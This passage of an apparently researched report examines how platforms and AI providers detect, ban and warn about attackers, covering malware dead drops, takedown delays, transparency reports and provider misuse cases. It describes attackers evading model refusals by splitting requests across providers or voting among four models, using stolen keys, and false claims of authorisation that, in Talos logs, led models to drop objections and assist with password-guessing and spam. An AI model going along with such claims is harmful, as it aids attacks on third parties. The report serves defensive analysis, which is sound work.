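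Mascellino reports that the victim also pays the bill. x47.c is advertised as having a separate attack that uses a valid key to send repeated requests until the owner's credit runs out. Flare's *Mycelium Framework* describes another advertised botnet that sorts infected machines partly by their AI access, so that its operator can assign work to them. Both advertisements show that sellers expect buyers to value a victim's AI access, though neither proves that criminals exploit it on a large scale.

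Attackers may avoid commercial providers. PromptLock, a ransomware prototype built by researchers at New York University, gets its instructions from a model running on the infected machine. Attackers can also use models on other people's poorly secured servers. Fishbein cites a survey that found more than 175,000 exposed servers running Ollama, a program for hosting models. She considers such servers the most durable source of access. These servers often run less capable models, but choosing from a short list of actions may not require a very capable one.

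### Why each provider may have only a fragment

Attackers can split their requests across accounts or companies. Google could in principle compare all the activity under the 73 keys in the Gemini CLI case, looking for shared addresses or similar requests. Hugging Face could have done the same with LAMEHUG's tokens. But no AI provider can search another's logs, so this comparison is much harder when the requests go to several companies.

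CLOSEDQUORUM was built to have models from several companies vote on the same decision. A provider could see the question and its own model's answer, but not the other votes or which action won. Mistral, for instance, might have a record of its model voting to steal data without knowing whether the implant did so. If Mistral closed the account, it might reasonably think it had stopped the attack, even though the other three models continued to vote.

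The same design makes refusals less effective. Fetterman says that using four providers makes a decision more likely even if one or two don't respond or a model's safeguards get in the way. Suppose each provider blocked 90% of the requests, independently of the others. All four would block a given request about 66% of the time (0.9⁴), so at least one model would answer about a third of the time. In practice the models might well refuse the same requests, which would make the system less robust than in this example. An attacker would also have to maintain four working accounts.

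An attacker could also divide the work, asking one provider to interpret a list of files and another to write a script. Each request might then look like ordinary office work or programming. The providers would see less than they do with CLOSEDQUORUM's voting, because none of them would receive the whole question. A reseller that passed all the requests to different models could see them together, but only if it kept records and reviewed them.

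The combination is easier to notice on the infected machine. Talos advises defenders to look for a program that contacts several AI services and also does something suspicious, such as reading credentials stored by Windows or injecting code into another program. Many legitimate programs contact one AI service, but far fewer contact several and also behave suspiciously.

A copy of the malware can also bring the fragments together, because it may contain the keys for every provider it uses. An investigator could then tell each company which account to examine. The keys in the public CLOSEDQUORUM sample were placeholders, so they didn't identify any accounts for DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral or Google to look up.

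## How cloud, paste-site and messaging platforms remove attackers

Cloud-storage companies, paste sites and messaging apps were closing attackers' accounts long before AI providers had to. A takedown usually starts with an outside report. The platform requires proof of the abuse, which it reviews before removing the content. It may then look for related accounts, and the affected user may appeal.

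Much of the evidence on how well this works comes from Yao and colleagues, who ran their analysis tool, Marsea, on the 3,000 malware samples they had drawn at random and the 7,000 from Netskope. Of these 10,000 samples, Marsea identified 893, from 97 malware families, that abused 29 online services. When the researchers checked, 430 of the 893 still had working content online. They reported all of this content to the platforms, a total of 129 items such as files, posts and code repositories.

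### Getting a report to someone who can act

Some content stays online because nobody reports it. In May 2011, someone published a WordPress page that told malware called Symmi which server to contact next. The page was still there eleven years later, in 2022. WordPress then removed all three pages that researchers reported, and took seven days on average to respond. A security company that detects Symmi can protect its own customers by blocking the malware, and may never tell WordPress about the page.

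Other abuse reports never arrive. abuse.ch's *Measuring Reaction Time of Abuse Desks* (2018) describes what happened when a project that lists malware-distributing websites began emailing the companies that hosted them. Some abuse mailboxes didn't exist, and others were full. Spam filters rejected reports because they contained the malicious web address. Some support desks accepted messages only from customers. Others asked the sender to click a confirmation link or fill in a web form, which an automated system can't easily do. Some large hosts replied under a new subject line without quoting the report, so the project couldn't tell which report they had answered.

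Yao and colleagues had to find each platform's reporting channel, which might be an email address, a form or a single "report" button, and they filed reports one by one. That is manageable for 129 items, but a company that finds thousands a month would struggle.

A report also needs proof, because a reviewer who opens a dead drop (a post that hides a server's address) may see only a meaningless string. Marsea gets this proof by running the malware in a laboratory and supplying made-up replies in place of the online service's, so that the malware keeps running even if the original content has disappeared. It then tracks what the malware does with each reply, such as saving it as a file and running it, or extracting an address and connecting to it. The report can then name the account and the content, and explain how the malware uses them. In a check against 20 samples that the researchers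 had analysed by hand, Marsea correctly identified 40 of 43 such uses.

Some platforms, including Google, gave the researchers no way to attach this evidence, so reviewers of a reported Google Drive file presumably had to judge it without the malware that showed what it was for. Pastebin did receive the evidence for a post used by malware called Zusy, and removed both the post and the account behind it. The post contained settings for a cryptocurrency miner and had stayed up for months after the malware appeared on VirusTotal, a file-checking service.

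The next obstacle is the abuse desk's priorities, which outsiders rarely see. *Tickets to Hide* (Bijmans, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2026) studies records that Dutch investigators seized from a hosting company with a long reputation for tolerating abuse. Over nine years, the company received 1.3 million abuse reports and sent its customers about 9,000 notices. One notice may have covered many reports, but the gap is still large. The company often acted on reports of child sexual abuse material and spam, and mostly ignored those about copyright or about customers probing other computers for weak points. It responded better to blocklists, network partners and the police, which could hurt its business, than to individuals who complained.

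That company is hardly typical, and a platform such as GitHub has more reason to protect its reputation. But every abuse desk has to decide which reports to read first. The 2015 industry guidelines that Bijmans and colleagues cite give botnet command and control (C2) "high" priority, below child sexual abuse material but above phishing and malware files. A dead drop might not get that priority, because it doesn't look like a C2 server.

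### Removing enough, but not too much

Deleting the reported item may not be enough, because the attacker can post another if the account stays open. Many attackers keep updating their content after researchers have caught the malware. On GitHub, the last update to an abused item came an average of 173 days after the malware was first submitted to VirusTotal.

Some services have no accounts to close. Eight of the 29 that Marsea identified only return a program's internet address, its location or the time, and malware used them to gather information about the infected machine. Yao and colleagues suggest that such services require users to identify themselves, but that would make the services harder to use for a very large number of harmless programs, and attackers could get the same information elsewhere.

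Where accounts do exist, one report can lead to many removals. After finding that malware called Ursu read a post on Pastebin, researchers checked the poster's account and found 46 more posts. One contained a script that fetched a post from a second account, which led to another 30. Pastebin removed all 76. The researchers call the first group "potentially malicious" and don't say that they matched every post to malware, so some may have been harmless.

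Outsiders can run this search only where the platform lets them see an account's other content. Ten of the 20 services examined allowed this. A Slack webhook (an address that lets a program post messages) revealed nothing about its creator. The platform can always run the search itself, and can also use login records.

A platform can also search for dead drops by decoding method, as WordPress could with Mudrop's. Fuller and colleagues needed only seven methods for all the dead-drop samples they found. More than 40% of the samples used several layers of encoding, so a platform that tried common decodings one at a time would miss many dead drops. The researchers tested searching by method from outside the platform, using the method from malware called Banload. They decoded random Pastebin posts and found 13 more dead drops, seven of which pointed to the same server as the original.

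Their method checks each decoded address against lists of known malicious ones, so it works badly on the first day of an attack, when the server isn't on any list yet. Eight of the 72 suspected dead drops they reported to providers existed before their servers were listed. At the time of the test, 43 of the 67 servers behind these dead drops were still online, so many of the removals probably cut a working connection.

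Removing the first file in a chain is also worthwhile. Yao and colleagues followed 14 samples that relied only on online services at the start of an infection. These fetched 15 more pieces of malware, and the later ones depended increasingly on servers that the attackers ran. If Google removes the first program from Drive, a newly infected machine may never receive the rest, though machines that already have the later malware would be unaffected.

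Platforms can also make the opposite mistake and remove something legitimate. Some malware downloads ordinary software from GitHub, including Xray-core, a networking project with 39 contributors and stars from 8,499 users. A platform that deleted everything malware contacted would have removed it. The researchers left such projects out of their reports and looked for signs that might distinguish them from malicious ones. Across 13 repositories, introductory files averaged 91 lines for legitimate projects and one line for malicious ones. That difference could help a reviewer decide what to look at, but many honest beginners write no introduction.

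Users can appeal these mistakes, but there is very little evidence on how appeals turn out. Neither Yao and colleagues nor Fuller and colleagues report an appeal. An attacker with a disposable account has little reason to appeal, since opening another is easier. Someone whose account was hijacked has good reason to, but the appeal is only useful if the platform's notice explains which file or login caused the problem and a reviewer re-examines the evidence instead of repeating the first decision. The platform also has to remove the attacker's access before it restores the account, or the abuse will resume.

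### How long the platforms took

Response times in the Marsea study range from a day to more than four months. The last column below comes from the researchers' later conference slides.

| Platform | Average response | Removed, according to the paper | Removed, according to the slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pastebin | 1 day | 13 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| Discord | 2 days | 17 of 21 | 19 of 21 |
| Dropbox | 11 days | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
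| Telegram | 14 days | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GitHub | 103 days | 1 of 27 | 16 of 27 |
| Google | 138 days | 11 of 42 | 31 of 42 |

Nine other services received 14 reports between them and removed 12 items. With so few reports, one difficult case could change a platform's result. Telegram, for example, removed both channels reported to it, while Facebook and Twitter each received one report and did not remove the item. The difference between Pastebin and GitHub is too large to explain this way, although it reflects only how they treated one group of researchers in one period.

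A response also does not always mean removal. GitHub's 103 days ended when it opened an investigation, so it took longer than that to act. GitHub was still one of the platforms that kept the researchers informed, while Pastebin took reports through a ticket system and did not involve them further. The researchers recommend closer collaboration, which probably helps in complicated cases, but Pastebin did very well without it.

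Google's results varied by product. The 42 slow reports concerned Google Drive. Blogspot, which Google also owns, removed all four items and responded in five days on average. A reviewer can read a public Blogspot page directly, whereas a Drive file may be a program that someone has to analyse. Drive also attracted far more of this malware than any other service in the study. Either difference could explain the delay, but the researchers don't establish a cause.

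The paper gives an average response time of 24 days across platforms. This understates the typical wait, because most reports went to slow platforms. If each platform's average applies to all the reports it received, the average wait per report was about 69 days.

Removals continued after the researchers wrote the paper, and the total in the slides is 103 of 129, with nearly all of the increase coming from GitHub and Google. Georgia Tech's news item *Playing Hide and Seek with a New Breed of Malware* reports this as 79.8% and says that the tool lets defenders "purge" nearly 80% of the malware. That claim is overstated, because the platforms removed online content while the malware stayed on the infected machines. The figure does show that many of the early failures were delays, though a removal in the sixth month does little for a victim whose passwords were stolen in the first week.

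An earlier and longer delay preceded these. On average, 253 days passed between the creation of an abused item and the malware's first submission to VirusTotal. This figure mostly measures how long the malware went unnoticed, rather than how quickly the platform reacted. The 37 items on GitHub and Dropbox also raise it considerably, and the average for the other 92 is about 95 days. In a few cases the delay was negative because the attacker created the content after the malware was already known.

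Both sets of figures probably make the platforms look worse than they were. The researchers could measure only content that was still online when they started, so they missed anything a platform had found and removed promptly. But the 253 days suggest that a faster abuse desk would solve only part of the problem. Even if Google had answered every report the same day, most of these items would have been online for weeks or months before anyone had a malware sample to report.

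Hosting companies have a longer record, though it covers websites that distribute malware rather than accounts used for C2. In 2018, abuse.ch timed the response to 38,924 reports, and the sites went offline after an average of three days and two hours. About 16% of the companies averaged less than six hours, while the slowest took almost 20 days. Abuse.ch (2019) reports that the average had reached eight days and ten hours by January 2019, and was more than a month at the three Chinese networks with the most malware sites.

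The average would have risen even if hosts had not become slower. The project had been timing responses for only about two months when it published the first average, which excluded sites that were still online. The slowest cases could enter the figures only after those sites went offline.

There is no current figure to compare with these. The *Statistics* page on abuse.ch now carries only a notice that the statistics are unavailable. Some platforms publish totals for their own removals, but these count actions and rarely include how long each one took.

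### Changes to rules and features

A platform can also rely less on reports by changing the feature that attackers use. Discord announced in November 2023 that links to uploaded files would expire after about a day when used outside the app. In the Marsea study, 49 samples downloaded programs from Discord. Links like theirs would now expire without anyone reporting them, and malware that carries an expired link can't get a new one unless it has another source of instructions. The change does less to stop the other 37 samples that used Discord, because they sent information out through it and didn't need a lasting link.

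Pastebin had already removed its public search in 2020 and restricted the bulk access that let outsiders scan new posts. This made it harder to trawl the site for leaked passwords and for dead drops, which may be why Fuller and colleagues had to fetch posts at random. Such restrictions put more of the responsibility on Pastebin, because fewer outsiders can search the site.

Since 2021, GitHub's rules have explicitly allowed people to publish malware and attack code for research, while banning the use of GitHub to deliver malware in an attack or to manage C2 servers. Security researchers had good reasons to want this distinction, but it means that GitHub may have to allow a file in one repository and remove an identical file from another. Reviewers therefore need evidence of how someone is using the file, which a report containing only a link doesn't provide.

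Telegram's best-known change came in September 2024, a month after its founder, Pavel Durov, was arrested in France. Durov said the company would respond to valid legal requests by giving authorities the phone numbers and internet addresses of users who broke its rules. This might help identify the person behind a botnet, but to interrupt the botnet's commands, Telegram has to remove the channel or bot (an automated account) that carries them.

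Google has disrupted some C2 on its own services without waiting for an outside report. In 2025, its threat researchers described malware from a Chinese state group that read its commands from Google Calendar events. Google developed a way to recognise the attackers' calendars, took them down and closed the cloud projects behind them. In 2026, it announced a similar operation against malware that communicated through Google Sheets. In both cases, Google's own investigators had the malware and could search the company's accounts, so nobody had to submit evidence through an abuse form. This works much better than the process Yao and colleagues encountered, but it depends on the investigators' interest, and a state espionage group is more likely to attract it than a common infostealer whose operator keeps a file on Drive.

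### Where attackers go after a takedown

The usual objection to takedowns is that they merely displace attackers, who can open a new account when they lose one. The best measurements of this displacement come from police operations against botnets, though such operations are larger and rarer than account closures. *Marked for Disruption* (Ife, Shen and colleagues, 2021) followed three malware operations that the authorities had targeted, directly or through a partner, in late 2015. It used download records from 12 million computers, sampled one day a week for a year.

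Dridex, Dorkbot and Upatre reacted very differently to disruption. Dridex, which stole banking details, used more servers and domains during a 60-day operation against it and continued to grow for months. Dorkbot's activity dropped sharply but soon recovered. Upatre, which installed other malware, declined for several weeks after Russian police arrested the people behind Dyre, its main partner. Months later, it had moved from well-known email services to a file-hosting site and a large set of computer-generated domain names.

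It isn't clear how much of this the takedowns caused. Dridex's operators may have been retaliating, or may have had spare servers the authorities didn't know about. The authorities may also have targeted the servers that controlled the malware while separate ones kept distributing it. Dorkbot was already switching between servers before anyone intervened. Ife and colleagues could see where downloads came from but not who was behind them, so they couldn't tell an old operator with a new server from a new operator.

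A 2015 study of spam by Edwards and colleagues found that most takedowns had little effect after six weeks, but those that included seizing equipment lasted longer. This is discouraging for online platforms, because attackers can replace anything they lose when a platform closes their account.

Arnold (2026), writing for Spamhaus, reports that some heavily abused but legitimate networks cracked down harder on C2 servers in the second half of 2025. The number of C2 servers fell on almost all such networks, but Spamhaus's worldwide count rose by 24% to 21,425. Operators may have moved to more tolerant hosts, although growth in unrelated botnets would produce the same figures.

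Some takedowns seem to last. An abuse.ch tracker of servers used by several prolific botnets has been empty since police carried out Operation Endgame. But it wouldn't show operators who had switched to malware it doesn't track.

Yao and colleagues found only four malware families that had moved their content between accounts or platforms. Two moved to another account on the same service, one moved from GitHub to Discord, and one from Dropbox to Google Drive. All four changed their user names. The two that changed platforms kept the same file names, so Discord could have recognised the file if GitHub had shared the name. The researchers recognised a move only when the old and new content matched, so they would have missed an attacker who also changed the content. They also don't show that a takedown prompted any of the moves. The samples that used Dropbox and Google Drive both date from January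 2022, so that attacker may have been using both services at once.

Takedowns are harder to get around when the malware is already on victims' machines. The attacker can open a new Pastebin account in minutes, but an implant that knows only the old post won't find the new one. Outside the blockchain services, where nobody can delete the records, only five of about 6,700 dead-drop samples in the study by Fuller and colleagues had a second dead drop. Some may have had another kind of backup, such as a server address written into the malware. Even so, the researchers say that the removals disrupted at least 6,674 samples. An attacker without a backup has to infect those machines again after a takedown.

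Malware authors can prepare for account closures. Fugrafa, a malware family that Fuller and colleagues examined, calculates the names of the X accounts it will check. If X closes one account, the attacker can register the next name and the implants will look there. Once someone had given X the malware, X could run the same calculation and block the names before the attacker used them.

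## How AI providers find and cut off attackers

Paste site operators usually learn of an attack when someone reports it. AI providers already use software to scan much of what customers ask and the models answer, so they have a better chance of noticing an attack themselves. They still have to find the attacker's other accounts, decide how much access to remove and work out whom to warn.

### From a flagged request to a ban

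The first check is usually a classifier, a program that estimates whether a request or an answer is harmful. OpenAI looks for signs of malicious cyber activity in the products that use its most advanced models. When something looks unsafe, OpenAI may block the answer, send the request to a less capable model or refer the case for enforcement. Automated systems and human reviewers then consider how serious the activity is, what the law requires and whether the customer has done it before.

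OpenAI can also restrict an account without closing it. TechInformed, a technology news site, reports that under the company's cybersecurity plan, possible responses include lowering usage quotas, requiring a new login and moving the user to a more limited tier of access. These measures suit uncertain cases because a security tester who is wrongly suspected loses some time but keeps the account. However, a real attacker also keeps the account and might infer from the restrictions that OpenAI is watching.

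Investigators may start from a request that a classifier has already blocked. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a case from May 2026, when a classifier blocked requests for help with a grant application for potentially dangerous virus research. Anthropic investigated because the work was to take place at a military institute, and found a platform that gave dozens of researchers covert access to Claude from countries the company doesn't serve. It banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that disguised the platform's location, and informed other AI companies and government authorities. The operator returned within days. A few weeks later, it was using consumer subscriptions under new identities, and the platform's users were still reaching Claude through partner services that kept no record of their requests.

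Some leads come from outside the company. Anthropic discovered a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from researchers who track the Wagner Group, and built automated detection for similar behaviour. OpenAI (2025) banned ChatGPT accounts whose activity overlapped with hacking groups that two security companies, Proofpoint and Volexity, had already described. At least one of the accounts had a registration email address that the hackers reportedly also used for phishing. A provider can find such a match in its registration records without assessing any conversations, but only if the attacker reuses an address.

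Investigating one account can also reveal links to others. Anthropic traced one account's logins to proxies that a banned group of accounts had also used. The account belonged to a reseller, and more than a dozen unrelated customers had used it to exchange tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days.

A ban ends only the part of an operation that runs on the provider's service. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes Russian and Iranian propaganda campaigns that used ChatGPT. OpenAI closed the accounts, but *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that much of the material from the Russian campaign's fake research centre was apparently the work of local recruits who didn't know whom they were working for. Those recruits could keep producing material without ChatGPT.

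### Keys that belong to victims

When attackers use a customer's stolen API key, the provider has no attacker account to ban. Anthropic's September report describes criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a data-theft and extortion group, who stole AI keys during break-ins and used them to run further attacks. They used one victim's key for about three weeks, during which they broke into a French retail chain and continued to attack a non-profit. The report doesn't explain how their use of the key ended. In a separate case, an activist used only stolen keys for a month-long campaign against European political parties and media, and the requests blended in with those of the keys' owners.

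The provider can revoke a stolen key, but the replacement may be stolen too. Anthropic found criminals whose malware stayed on customers' machines and collected new logins as they appeared. Only the customer can clean the machine, and they may not know it is infected unless the provider tells them.

In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a US federal court in Virginia over the sale of stolen access to AI services. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), the network behind the sales, which the company calls Storm-2139, collected exposed customer credentials from public sources. Its members used them to enter AI services, including Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's cloud service for OpenAI's models, then altered what the services would do and resold the access. The buyers mainly made sexual images of celebrities. None of this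 involved malware, but attackers who want to use a model under someone else's name can buy access from the same kind of seller.

In the lawsuit, the court allowed Microsoft to seize a website that the network depended on and that Microsoft couldn't disable by itself. *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, notes that Microsoft filed the case under seal and that the court unsealed it in mid-January 2025. The operators therefore presumably had no warning of the seizure. Microsoft's *Proposed Amended Complaint* relies on existing statutes on hacking, copyright protection and trademarks, among others, so Microsoft didn't need a law about AI.

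The lawsuit also produced new evidence, as members of the network began to blame one another and some emailed Microsoft's lawyers to accuse others. By February 2025, Microsoft had named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and was preparing criminal referrals. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to protect possible criminal investigations. Microsoft considers the group's reaction a sign of powerful deterrence. The messages show that the lawsuit alarmed this group, but they are little evidence of how it affected other resellers, and the stolen keys in Anthropic's 2026 cases suggest that the trade survived.

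### The espionage campaign run through Claude Code

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers who were using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

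The attackers had built a system that gave Claude separate technical tasks and kept track of the overall attack. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. The attackers falsely claimed to work for legitimate security firms, and each task looked harmless by itself.

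Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. It doesn't name the exact signal, but at its peak the system sent thousands of requests, several per second, which is faster than any person could type. That speed gives investigators a reason to look, but it doesn't prove an attack, since a company's own automated agents may work just as fast.

According to SANS, a security-training organisation, Anthropic detected the operation within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity, which SANS considers fast for such a difficult case. Anthropic then spent ten days working out the extent of the operation. It banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations where it thought appropriate and worked with the authorities. The attackers may therefore have kept some access for up to three and a half weeks after the first confirmed activity.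 Anthropic later improved its cyber classifiers and began developing ways to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

When Anthropic published the case in November, security researchers complained about what it had left out. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, the British researcher Kevin Beaumont points out that the report has no indicators of compromise, such as the attackers' internet addresses or traces of their tools. Murray (2025) explains in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that other organisations therefore couldn't check whether the same campaign had hit them. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wanted to know which tasks AI had really accelerated, how often people had intervened and where the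 model had gone wrong.

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat-intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others with which it has sharing agreements, but didn't want to make them public. Anthropic could also contact the targets it knew about, but that wouldn't help an organisation that the group attacked through another company's model. Public indicators might have helped less than usual because the group relied mostly on freely available security tools, which legitimate testers also use. The group's internet addresses would probably have been the most useful indicators.

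### Comparable campaigns in 2026

The closest recent parallel is a Russian espionage operation that Anthropic calls GTG-20006. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, though some of these appeared only in the attackers' plans. Confirmed thefts included email from at least eight organisations, the software kit for a drone's vision system, and more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government authority.

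They also had AI agents check whether security products detected their malware and, if so, rebuild it until the products no longer did. A defender who learns to recognise one version may soon face another, so published indicators can go out of date quickly. A ban interrupts the rebuilding, at least until the attackers find another account or model.

Anthropic's September 2026 report names the malware and provides indicators of compromise for this operation and several others, which answers part of the criticism from the year before. But Anthropic doesn't explain in the report how it noticed GTG-20006 or how long the investigation took. In July, Microsoft had described how the group attacked hotel guests' devices, but Anthropic doesn't say whether that gave it a lead.

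The same details are missing for GTG-10007, a campaign by Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, against about 50 organisations. Anthropic banned their accounts and added monitoring to catch related activity. Without dates, readers can't tell whether the company has become faster at finding and cutting off attackers since 2025.

### What attackers' own logs show

Providers' reports describe the attackers they caught. In August 2026, Talos published evidence from the attackers' side. It had collected logs of prompts that people left on computers running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Gemini and similar tools. Talos found that false claims of authorisation often worked across models and platforms, and that the models often made no further checks.

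Refusals often failed to stop attackers. One operator used a model to build a tool for flooding targets with traffic, and seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions that could be used in such attacks. The model began refusing only after it had supplied the basic tool. Another attacker argued at length with a model that refused, then switched to one without safeguards, which did the work.

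Sometimes the model already had evidence that contradicted the customer's story. One operator acknowledged that a server didn't belong to the organisation under test, but the logs later show password-guessing against it. In another case, the model objected to a bulk mailing to people who had never signed up for the service. It dropped the objection when the operator said they were former users, although the project's records suggested otherwise. A reviewer who read these sessions in full might have caught both contradictions.

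The logs can't show how often safeguards fail, because they come from people careless enough to leave them behind, and an attacker whose first request was refused would leave little to find. They also may not show whether the provider later closed an account. But they are good evidence that a customer could get harmful help from several companies' models by making an unsupported claim.

Refusing all such requests would shut out legitimate researchers. One log listed the systems a client had authorised for testing and those it had excluded. The researcher, who appeared to be genuine, produced more than 40 findings with a model's help. Talos had trouble telling some real testers from impostors.

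OpenAI vets some customers in advance. Defenders approved under its Trusted Access for Cyber programme meet fewer refusals when they analyse malware or look for vulnerabilities, but safeguards still block activity such as stealing credentials. OpenAI announced that, from 1 June 2026, individuals with access to the most permissive models would have to turn on stronger account security. This makes sense because attackers have more reason to steal a vetted account. Attackers can also exploit the vetting itself. Anthropic describes criminals who led people through genuine identity checks and then took over the verified sessions.

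Anthropic reports finding no malicious cyber activity between December 2025 and August 2026 on its Claude Fable and Mythos models, which have extra safeguards. This is encouraging, but the finding depends on how well Anthropic can recognise misuse, which can look ordinary in the prompt logs.

### Warning other companies

An attacker banned by one provider may just move to another, and many attackers already use several. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes Chinese-language accounts that used ChatGPT for phishing and malware work. According to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025), they also used it to plan phishing automation that they wanted to run on DeepSeek's model. OpenAI also confirmed that an attacker it had disrupted was one Anthropic had recently reported. If the two companies found this attacker independently, a warning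 from whichever found it first might have saved the other some work.

Providers warn one another privately. Anthropic uncovered a network of deceptive dating apps whose operators used Claude for conversations and other companies' models for pictures and suggested replies. It shared the relevant details with those companies, and told Apple and Google how the apps were getting through their stores' reviews. Each conversation on its own looked like ordinary role-play, so the other providers might have had trouble recognising the scheme from their own records.

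The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, also announced in March 2025 that its members had formally agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. Such an agreement works only if it covers the companies an attacker uses. CLOSEDQUORUM, for example, was designed to use four.

Governments also receive warnings, usually directly from the provider. At a House Committee on Homeland Security hearing in December 2025, the chair asked the four witnesses what the Department of Homeland Security and its cybersecurity agency should prioritise. SANS reports that two of them, including Anthropic's Logan Graham, chose better sharing of threat information. Graham's answer suggests that at least one company already sharing such information didn't think the existing arrangements were good enough.

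Little is known about how quickly providers send private warnings. Anthropic's account of the 2025 espionage campaign gives no dates for its messages to victims, partners or authorities. Public warnings are slow. Anthropic published that account about two months after it detected the attack. OpenAI published *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, about an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning, on 30 September 2026, about twelve weeks after the earliest activity it had observed.

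Attackers can do a great deal of damage in that time. According to Anthropic, criminals linked to ShinyHunters went from one stolen developer credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. An investigation that takes days can't prevent a break-in like that, though it may prevent the next one. Another criminal stole several providers' keys from an AI company's testing system, then tried similar attacks on about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. A warning could have helped most of those companies if it was sent within a day, but after a week it would have been too late to help any of them.

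| | Older platforms | AI providers |
|---|---|---|
| Who detects the abuse | Mostly outside researchers who have the malware; sometimes the platform's own investigators, as with Google Calendar | Often the provider's own classifiers and investigators; outsiders when no model is involved, as with SesameOp |
| What the provider can disable | Files, posts, links, channels and accounts | Accounts, API keys, stored messages, individual answers and access to stronger models |
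| What remains after a takedown | The implant, and any backup channel | The implant, any stolen access that the provider hasn't found, and models from other providers |
| What the provider discloses | Totals for removals, rarely with response times; researchers measured averages from one day to more than four months | Selected cases, sometimes with the attackers' addresses and malware names; the espionage report gives the length of the investigation, but Anthropic's main 2026 cyber cases do not |

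## What transparency reports show about abuse

A transparency report is a company's own account of how it handled abuse and legal demands over a period, usually six months or a year. Many began as counts of government requests and copyright complaints, and they still tend to cover those subjects in the most detail. They rarely include how many accounts the company closed because malware was using them, or how long it took to close them.

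### Where malware goes in the totals

Discord's (2026) report for March 2025 to March 2026 sorts enforcement into 18 categories, with no separate category for malware. Malware distribution counts as a deceptive practice, along with phishing, credential theft and scams. Discord permanently disabled 275,858 accounts for deceptive practices and removed 185,388 servers (chat communities that users set up) for the same reason, about 80% of all the servers it removed. A criminal who ran a botnet through a Discord channel and a teenager who sold a stolen game account could count equally in these totals.

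Discord received 4.7 million reports of deceptive practices, but it doesn't separate the accounts it found itself from those that someone reported, or say how long it took to act. Users won 1,130 of 38,457 appeals in this category, or about 3%, although some of the appeals may have concerned warnings rather than bans.

Spam leads to far more account bans than all other abuse combined. Discord disabled 47.8 million accounts for spam and 3.2 million for all other reasons, so readers could learn almost nothing about malware from the total of 51 million.

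GitHub leaves malware out of some of its figures. *Appeals and other reinstatements* defines the abuse it covers as violations of the site's rules "except for spam, phishing, and malware". The headline numbers in GitHub's *Transparency Center* cover requests for user information, copyright takedowns, automated scanning and reinstatements, with no count for malware. Under GitHub's policy, people decide all appeals, and a second reviewer is brought in when the first is inclined to uphold their own decision. But outsiders can't see how often this process corrects a mistaken malware ban.

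In April 2026, GitHub added figures for all of 2025, as its *Developer policy update* announced. They include 645 complaints about tools for getting around copy protection, 41% more than the year before, according to TorrentFreak's *GitHub Reports DMCA Takedown Record and Surging Anti-Circumvention Claims*. A similar count for malware would be useful, given how slowly GitHub responded to the reports from Yao and colleagues.

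At larger companies, the first difficulty is finding the right report. One that Google published in August 2025 covers Search, Maps, Play, Shopping and YouTube, but not Drive or Calendar, both of which attackers have used for command and control. Microsoft's *Report Summaries* lists separate reports for Azure, GitHub and two versions of Copilot, among others, and Microsoft also files them for OneDrive, Outlook and Teams. This division is more useful because someone researching malware that hides commands in Outlook drafts can start with the Outlook report, though it will help only if it has a category for malware.

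### Anthropic's 11.4 million bans

OpenAI's and Google's threat reports on AI misuse show what attackers try, but because the companies choose which cases to describe, readers can't tell from them what share of attackers a provider catches. Anthropic publishes similar reports and also gives a total for banned accounts.

Anthropic's total has varied widely. *Platform Security* (2025) gives 1.1 million for the second half of 2024, and *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) gives 690,000 for the first half of 2025. The January edition of *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives 1.45 million. In July 2026, Anthropic reported 11.4 million for January to June.

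A nearly eightfold increase in half a year could mean that attackers opened far more accounts, that Anthropic got better at finding them, or that it had more users. A few resellers opening accounts in bulk could also have caused it. Anthropic doesn't break the total down by reason, so readers can't tell which explanation is right.

The bans also cover much more than attacks. In August 2025, Anthropic said it banned accounts for violating its usage policy. By January 2026, it also listed violations of its consumer and commercial terms and its rules on which countries it serves. A person who used Claude from an unsupported country could therefore be counted in the same total as someone who used it to run malware. The wider description might explain part of the rise during 2025, but the description didn't change between January and July 2026, when the total jumped.

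Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and overturned 42,000 bans. That is 11% of appeals and about 0.4% of bans. Neither percentage is the rate of mistaken bans, because most banned users didn't appeal and some of them may have had a good case. In the second half of 2024, about 4% of appeals succeeded. The increase may mean that Anthropic now makes more mistakes, or that it reviews appeals more generously.

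Anthropic doesn't say how quickly it acts on abuse or how many bans followed an outside report. It is more specific about child sexual exploitation. Of the 15,079 reports it sent to the US organisation that collects them, 12,614 came from matching files against known material and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new material. Anthropic could presumably publish a similar breakdown for malware.

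### The European Union's common template

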